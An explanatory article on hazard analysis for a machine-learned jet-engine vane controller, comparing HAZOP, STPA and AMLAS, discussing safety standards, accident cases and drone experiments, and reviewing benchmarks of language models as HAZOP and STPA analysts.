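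Their other objection is that people cannot practically set limits by hand for controllers with many inputs. That is a good reason to calculate the limits, but the results call for caution because reviewers would find them just as hard to check. For the vanes, which need only speed and inlet temperature, a few reviewed sets of limits look like the better choice. The case for automatic revision is stronger for a controller with dozens of inputs, if engineers can show that the model is accurate enough.

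Whichever approach a team takes, the change between sets needs its own safety argument. Bragg and Habli outline one for reinforcement learning, in which the system must always be in a safe configuration, moving safely to another one, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. They leave the evidence for each claim to future work. The last claim is particularly hard to support for the vanes because no single vane angle is safe in every phase of flight.

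### What should trigger a new study?

A controller that learns in service may change thousands of times in a flight, and a HAZOP team can't meet after each change. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose treating the certified state as a region instead of a point. Engineers would approve a range of changes in advance, and only a change outside that range would need a new decision. For the vanes, the range might be 2 degrees either side of the original schedule.

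Small changes can still add up. Suppose that learning opens the vanes by 2 degrees, which costs half a point of surge margin. The fuel controller adapts in a way that raises the pressure ratio by 1 per cent, and wear lowers the surge line by 0.5 per cent. Any two of these leave a margin of at least 7 per cent. All three together give

$$\frac{1.081 \times 0.995}{1.01} - 1 \approx 6.5\%,$$

which is below the required 6.6. The team should therefore approve a range for the combined effect on surge margin as well as for each controller.

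Eide and Holt also separate changes in the system from changes in its surroundings. If the system drifts, they would restrict it, re-evaluate it or take it out of service. If the surroundings drift, they would recertify the system for the new conditions or redefine where it may operate, because the old baseline is no longer the right comparison. This distinction is useful for planning reviews, although their framework is untested. An engine already in unfamiliar conditions, however, needs a safe limit immediately, before anyone can recertify it.

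Practical advice on modifications comes from IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution. It recommends an impact analysis for each modification and suggests automated tests that compare a changed model with the original pass criteria. It also suggests including a data scientist in the hazard analysis. Applied to the vane table, the triggers might be:

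| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The design intent changes | The manufacturer adopts a schedule that gives more thrust | Repeat the study of the vane controller |
| The controller changes | Its commands leave the approved range, or it gains an input | Repeat the constraint tests and review the affected rows |
| The engine changes | Tests show a lower surge line, or mechanics replace a worn linkage | Recalculate the limits and reset or check what the network has learned |
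| A connected system changes | The nozzle actuators now share the vanes' hydraulic pump | Look for shared causes across the tables |
| Operating conditions change | An airline flies the engine in colder air than the team considered | Restrict operation until the team has studied the new conditions |
| Experience contradicts the table | Vanes stick for a reason that no row lists | Add the cause and check whether it affects other rows |

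A single strange reading shouldn't permanently tighten a limit, since the sensor may be at fault. Eide and Holt would hold such a reading until a repeat or a check of its origin confirms it. If the failure proves real, the system must be tested for it before it can be certified again.

Ideally the team notices trouble before an accident. Bragg and Habli call early warnings leading indicators, as opposed to lagging ones such as accident records. For the vanes, leading indicators could include a rising number of corrections by the safety layer or a growing gap between the commanded and achieved positions. A steady engine with no corrections would need only the scheduled reviews.

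### The table as evidence in a safety case

A safety case has to show that the controller meets its constraints and that these are the right constraints. The vane table contributes mainly to the second part. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out a six-stage method called AMLAS for building the safety case of a machine-learned component. Each stage has a template for part of the argument, and the developers fill it in with their own evidence. For the "more" value row, this might be:

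| AMLAS stage | Contribution from the vane example |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The row, its 5-degree limit and the range of speeds and temperatures it covers |
| 2. Requirements | The network's commands stay within the limit even when the speed sensor reads 0.5 points high |
| 3. Data | Accurate recordings from every part of the speed range, including rarely used parts |
| 4. Learning | A record of how engineers trained the network and why they chose that design |
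| 5. Verification | Tests on data that the network did not learn from, concentrating on conditions near the limit |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the real processor, a list of assumptions such as the 0.2-second delay, and monitoring in service |

The second stage is fairly simple for the vanes because the limit is already a number that the network's output must satisfy. In Paterson and colleagues' example of a road-sign detector, by contrast, the developers must translate a requirement to detect stop signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres into a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure, and justify the translation.

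AMLAS does not check the hazard analysis. Its first stage includes an explicit assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements. If the HAZOP team missed a cause, the developers could complete all six stages correctly and still build an unsafe controller. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence about the study, such as who took part, which deviations they considered and why they dismissed some.

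The sixth stage connects the safety case to the review triggers. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component against its requirements while it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements are still suitable. In their real example, a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer sometimes identified cancer correctly in use but marked too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had not included this hazard, so the team revised the analysis. An online check against the old requirements could have missed the problem because the diagnosis was correct.

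AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that finish learning before they enter service. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, replacing the fixed data sets of the third stage with plans for training, internal testing and verification. They also want the log of errors in service to record sequences of states, not just single outputs. A vane team would need those sequences to investigate oscillation. Neither version gives a full procedure for a controller that keeps learning in flight, where the network in use may no longer be the one that passed verification.

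### What do the standards allow?

IEC 61508, the main general standard for functional safety, covers electronic systems whose failure could harm people, and its published edition dates from 2010. According to the IET's 2024 guidance, industry standards based on functional safety principles did not address AI-generated solutions and had deterred the use of AI.

That is beginning to change. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a voting draft of definitions for the third edition, adds "software technology classes" for AI. According to IET, the framework behind these classes considers how directly an application can affect safety and how far engineers can justify its technology under established safety principles. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the proposed scope of the new edition's first part covers class I software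 directly, and class II only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The extra requirements are unfinished too. They build on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report that describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page for the first part of TS 22440, lists three uses that the requirements will cover: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The third part, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026.

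For the vane controller, the second of those uses is the easiest to justify now. The developers could treat the network as untrusted and base their safety claim on a conventional program that corrects its commands. IET also expects many systems to need a rule-based protective layer around the AI. Fixed or pre-approved limits suit this approach better, because a protective layer that learns its own limits would raise the same questions as the network.

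Cars already have a separate document on AI and safety, PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). SCSC (2022), a British network of safety engineers, offers guidance for any industry. It asks developers to show that a system tolerates inputs unlike those in its training, though SCSC does not yet consider its own objectives proven through use. An aircraft engine still needs approval under aviation rules. IET identifies DO-178C as the main document that authorities use to approve commercial aviation software, and lists it among the standards whose processes did not yet address AI.

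## Which hazards does the method miss, and do other methods find them?

An aviation authority can judge only the hazards that a team has listed, and a guide-word table for a single output tends to miss certain kinds. The team can find some of these by rewriting the design intent or adding a node, but it needs a different method or an experiment to find the rest.

### Correct by the rules, wrong for the situation

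In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in a crosswind, touching down on one side first. Its software blocked the brakes until tests indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. According to slides by Thomas (2018), the tests were a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. Some wheels had not touched down and others were sliding on water, so the software, working as designed, kept the wheel brakes off for 4 seconds and the reverse thrusters off for 9. By then the aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

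A HAZOP team could have found this if it had written the design intent as braking once the aircraft had landed. The deviation "no braking" would then have led the team to ask how an aircraft could land without its load and wheel speed passing their thresholds. If the intent was only to brake once those thresholds were passed, the software never deviated from it, so the team could have missed the problem.

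The vane table has a similar weakness. If a bird strike bends some compressor blades, the compressor can surge while the vanes follow their schedule precisely, and no row for the angle applies. Because the design intent also requires enough surge margin, the team should apply "less" to the margin as well as to the angle.

### Two controllers and one engine

Atherton's MIT master's thesis, *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability* (2005), describes a turbofan engine with two independent computer channels. During an engine start, the channels powered up at different times and scheduled the maximum possible fuel flow. A fireball briefly appeared at the back of the engine. When the pilots commanded a shutdown, the fuel valve failed to close.

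This happened while engineers were testing the engine on the aircraft, and they corrected it before certification. But the software had already passed extensive checks, including ground tests of the engine. The later analysis found about seven errors in the requirements for the affected part, only two of them new in that version of the software. Other factors had masked the rest.

A table for fuel flow would include "more", but a team studying only one channel would have little reason to ask what happens if the other channel starts later. The team would need the guide words "early", "late", "before" and "after", and a node for the link between the channels. The pilots had also operated the system in a way the designers did not foresee, so the team would have needed someone who knew how crews start engines.

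Controllers with different jobs can also be unsafe together, just as small changes from learning and wear can add up. In the running example at 70 per cent speed, either opening the vanes 8 degrees too far or adding enough fuel to raise the pressure ratio by 1.9 per cent alone uses up the spare surge margin. If the vanes are 5 degrees too far open and the fuel controller raises the ratio by 1 per cent, each deviation is within its limit, but together they leave a surge margin of 6.3 per cent, below the required 6.6.

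The team can limit the combination instead. If $d_i$ is the size of each deviation and $L_i$ is the size at which it would use up the spare margin alone, the rule is roughly

$$\sum_i \frac{d_i}{L_i} \le 1.$$

The sum is $5/8 + 1/1.9 \approx 1.15$, so the combination breaks the rule. The same rule works for several small deviations at once. A worksheet can't list all of these, because nine rows each for the vanes, fuel and nozzle would give 351 pairs and 2,925 sets of three. A single row for "less surge margin", with a fault tree to trace its causes, is much more practical.

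### No known answer

Guide words such as "more" and "less" describe an output relative to a correct one, which may be unknown. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) studied three AI systems, including a program that learns to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards.

The program has to learn the best dose for each patient, so nobody can write down a dosing schedule in advance. But a team can define the guide word "more" by its effect: a dose is too large if it lowers the patient's blood sugar to a dangerous level. Guide words are harder to apply to images because people disagree about which images are acceptable. A team has to decide whose losses count before any guide word is useful, and its answer may depend on whom it consults.

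When inputs are unlike the training data, the team can identify a row for the HAZOP table but cannot complete it by discussion. Suppose the vane network learned only from speeds between 65 and 100 per cent, and the engine stops burning fuel in flight and slows to 30 per cent. Applying the guide word "other than" to the operating conditions would produce a suitable row, but nobody has specified what the network should command at 30 per cent, or knows what it would command. Someone has to run the network in those conditions to find out what it does.

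### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the view that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when no component has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. First, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Second, it draws the control structure, which shows each controller with its commands and feedback. Third, it looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Finally, it works out why each unsafe action could happen.

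There are four types of unsafe control action, and Leveson and Thomas subdivide the second. Most correspond to deviations in the vane table:

| STPA type | Example for the vanes | Closest guide word |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The engine slows but no command to close the vanes arrives | "No" value |
| Provided when it is never safe | A maintenance command swings the vanes through their full range in flight | "Commission" in SHARD |
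| Provided, but insufficient or excessive | The command is 8 degrees too far open at 71 per cent speed | "More" or "less", for value or rate |
| Provided in the wrong direction | The vanes open while the engine slows | "Reverse" rate |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Fuel flow rises before the vanes have opened | "Early", "late", "before" or "after" |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The vanes start to close with the engine but stop at −20 degrees instead of −39.7 | "No" rate, then "more" value |

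Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete as categories, but an analyst can still overlook cases within them. Rate, for example, has no category of its own, so the team has to treat it as a parameter of the command and ask whether it could be excessive, insufficient or in the wrong direction. If the team writes the control action only as "set the vane angle", it could miss the 2-degree oscillation from the earlier example, because every angle in that oscillation is acceptable. The handbook covers instability in a footnote about badly tuned controllers. The vane table is the better prompt for finding oscillation.

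STPA handles context better. Each unsafe control action must include the actual conditions that make it unsafe, regardless of what the controller detects. For the Warsaw crash, the entry would be "the software does not provide braking after touchdown", and the team would then look for causes, such as a wet runway or a crosswind. The handbook's aircraft braking example includes both causes, but it was written 25 years after the crash, so it does not show that STPA would have predicted the accident.

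The control diagram also makes it easier to see when two controllers act on the same process. Leveson and Thomas warn that each may make wrong assumptions about what the other will do. In the last step, the team considers why a controller might send an unsafe command and why a machine might not carry out a safe one, which are the same two sources of error as in the vane example.

A HAZOP team may decide that an existing safeguard makes a deviation acceptable, while an STPA team keeps the unsafe action on its list because the safeguard might fail in the worst case. This makes the list longer, but it is useful where one cause, such as lost hydraulic pressure, could disable both the vanes and their protection.

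### Finding failures by experiment

STPA does not reveal what a neural network will do in unfamiliar conditions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines it with experiments on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers divide a mission into phases, list unsafe control actions for each, and then disturb the trained controller to see which occur. The results should guide further training, after which the engineers repeat the analysis.

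Their example is a simulated quadrotor drone that delivers a package in a forest. It must stay below 15 metres per second, keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within half a metre of the target. The researchers trained it for 20 million time steps on the whole mission, which they divided into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of an obstacle and must reach a target on the other.

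They identified four unsafe actions for this phase:

- The drone does not avoid an obstacle.
- It makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle.
- It acts too late.
- It does not turn away strongly enough.

In 20 runs with one tree and no wind, the drone always reached its target. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90 per cent of runs. Wind had a larger effect:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate (per cent) |
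|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2.25 | 100 |
| 4.5 | 95 |
| 9 (medium wind) | 55 |
| 18 | 40 |

The medium-wind result is almost certainly not chance. If wind made no difference, the odds that all nine failures would fall in the windy runs and none in the 20 calm ones are below one in a thousand. The three-tree result is weaker. With equal failure rates, both failures would occur in the three-tree runs about a quarter of the time. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a fairly high failure rate $p$. Solving

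$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05$$

gives $p \approx 0.14$, so a drone that fails 14 per cent of the time would still pass all 20 runs once in every 20 attempts.

A guide-word table would probably have predicted the kinds of failure. For the avoidance manoeuvre, "no", "late" and "less" give three of the four unsafe actions, and SHARD's "commission" gives the fourth, an unneeded manoeuvre. The table would also have included "more". The researchers' list includes manoeuvres that are too weak but not ones that are too strong, although the drone made both in medium wind. The researchers also put weak manoeuvres under "stopped too soon, applied too long", whereas the handbook puts insufficient action under the second type of unsafe action.

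A team could easily have named wind as a cause, but it could not have predicted that the success rate would fall from 95 to 55 per cent as the wind speed rose from 4.5 to 9 metres per second. It also would not have known that the drone flew too close to the tree even in calm air. In some of the successful runs, the drone broke the 0.25-metre limit without crashing.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in wind up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles that do not vary in size. This is too generous, because their own list of hazards includes flying too close to an obstacle, and at 4.5 metres per second the drone failed one run in 20. They added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close, but leave the results to later work.

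Their full plan is to vary eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, delayed motors, fog and moving obstacles. Testing every combination at five levels each, with 20 runs per combination, would take about 7.8 million runs. The researchers acknowledge the computational burden and propose concentrating on risky regions, which could miss rare failures elsewhere. The experiments also depend on an accurate simulator. For the vanes, a similar search could vary the speed sensor's error, the hydraulic delay and the rate of deceleration, and record the lowest surge margin in each run.

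### Comparisons between methods and teams

The available studies only approximate the most relevant comparison, in which separate teams would apply HAZOP and STPA to the same learned controller and count the hazards each team found. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts work out how each component could fail and what would follow. The experiment did not include HAZOP. Participants using STPA were on average 12 per cent more effective than those using FMEA and 21 per cent more effective than those using fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA participants and 28 minutes longer than the fault tree participants.

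Sun and Li (2021) did include HAZOP in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, using an automatic emergency brake as the example. (FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, looks at how normal variations in different activities can combine.) Sun and Li judged how suitable the methods were for automated vehicles rather than how many hazards each one found. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, which considers how each of a system's functions might fail. Qi and colleagues, who had earlier based HILLS on HAZOP, call STPA "arguably more effective" for complex systems that learn.

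*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time over five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This supports doing a careful analysis, but it doesn't show which method is better, because there was no HAZOP study of the same service to compare it with.

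The most detailed counts for a HAZOP-based method come from HAZOP-UML, Guiochet's adaptation of HAZOP for robots. It applies guide words to diagrams of the robot's tasks and of the messages between robot and user. Three analysts each studied one robot, and a colleague checked their work. The counts below combine both types of diagram.

| | Mobile factory robot (PHRIENDS) | Walking aid (MIRAS) | Factory transport robot (SAPHARI) |
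|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Engineer | Postdoctoral researcher | PhD student |
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations interpreted | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Distinct hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Guiochet rates the three projects as similarly complex, yet the engineer interpreted 45 per cent of the deviations and the PhD student 6 per cent. The study with the fewest interpreted deviations listed the most hazards, so the length of a worksheet is a poor measure of how many hazards the analyst found. Each analyst had a different robot, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to the analyst and how much to the robot.

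Robot experts and a safety analyst had also done a preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler early review, of the walking aid. HAZOP-UML found all of its hazards and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Two hazards appeared only in the study of tasks and two others only in the study of messages, so it was worth doing both. Each project took less than half a month of one person's work. But the diagrams did not include conditions such as lighting, so the method had a gap similar to the one that wind exposed in the drone.

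A manufacturer could estimate how much its own studies miss by using two independent teams. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, with $m$ in common, a rough estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If the teams find 20 and 15 hazards, with 12 in common, they have found 23 of an estimated 25 (20 × 15 / 12). The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams lack the same expertise, they will miss the same hazards and the estimate will be too low.

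### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models can produce worksheets much faster than a team. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 rows in 20 minutes. They had few industrial studies to check the rows against, so they relied on comparisons between workflows and on expert judgement.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, the same diagram of a chemical process and compared their worksheets with one written by experts. The models' worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' version, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets use a standard vocabulary, so a row can resemble an expert's while giving the wrong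 cause. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures. For the vanes, a model might suggest that a mechanic inspect the linkage when the engine needs a second sensor.

If Liang and Sin's 200 rows had the same share of valid scenarios, engineers would have to reject between 126 and 162 of them. Liang and Sin used different models and a different workflow, so the true number could be much lower, but engineers may spend more time checking the rows than they save in writing them.

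Models are also unreliable at judging how serious a hazard is. Car manufacturers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can avoid harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D, or "QM", which means no special level is needed. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Every case involved a vehicle that produced drive force when it should not have.

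The best score for the safety level was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A simple program with fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of level A, B and C hazards that they rated as QM, a dangerous error, from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. One model reached the highest accuracy, 53.3 per cent, with this kind of prompt, but QM is so common in the data that a model can improve its accuracy by choosing it more often.

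The models often left out context. In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road that unexpectedly accelerates into another car 33 metres ahead. A model described the road as straight and left out the slope and the distance. In another case, someone was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts thought people could probably avoid a collision and assigned level B, but the model rated a collision as very hard to avoid and assigned level D.

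Wu and colleagues conclude that the models describe hazards better than they rate them, which is true of listing the people at risk, where scores approached 1 out of 1. But no model scored above 0.200 for describing the chain of events leading to the hazard, and working out that chain takes up most of a HAZOP study.

Language models may also share HAZOP's difficulty with several small deviations. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on 60 scenarios. The models scored between 0.975 and 1.000 when a single sensor passed its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high but still within their limits. A program that adds up how much of the margin each deviation uses, as in the vane and fuel example, would handle such cases more reliably if engineers know how the deviations combine.

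STPA did not solve the problem for models working alone. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not examine the system as a whole or follow up on their earlier answers. Tetteh and colleagues warn that a model may cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist. Their tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system in tests with models from five vendors. In an analysis of the tool's design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles meant to guide its analyses, and a weaker pair recovered 12. Results from older models such as GPT-4o may therefore understate what newer models can do.

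Language models are more useful for broadening a search that people then review. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyze an app that recommends hiking trails. The model generated 1,159 hazards from 145 possible losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. It then merged them into 50 under human supervision. The researchers say they would not have thought of many of these hazards, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions, without a systematic analysis. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* tested ChatGPT on emergency braking and electricity demand, and found that it may be inadequate alone but could outperform human experts in a carefully designed process.

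The order of work may also matter. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A team that starts from a model's worksheet might check its rows without looking for missing ones. For the vanes, it would be safer to complete the ordinary study first and then ask a model for additional causes, which an engineer could check against the design or test in the simulator.
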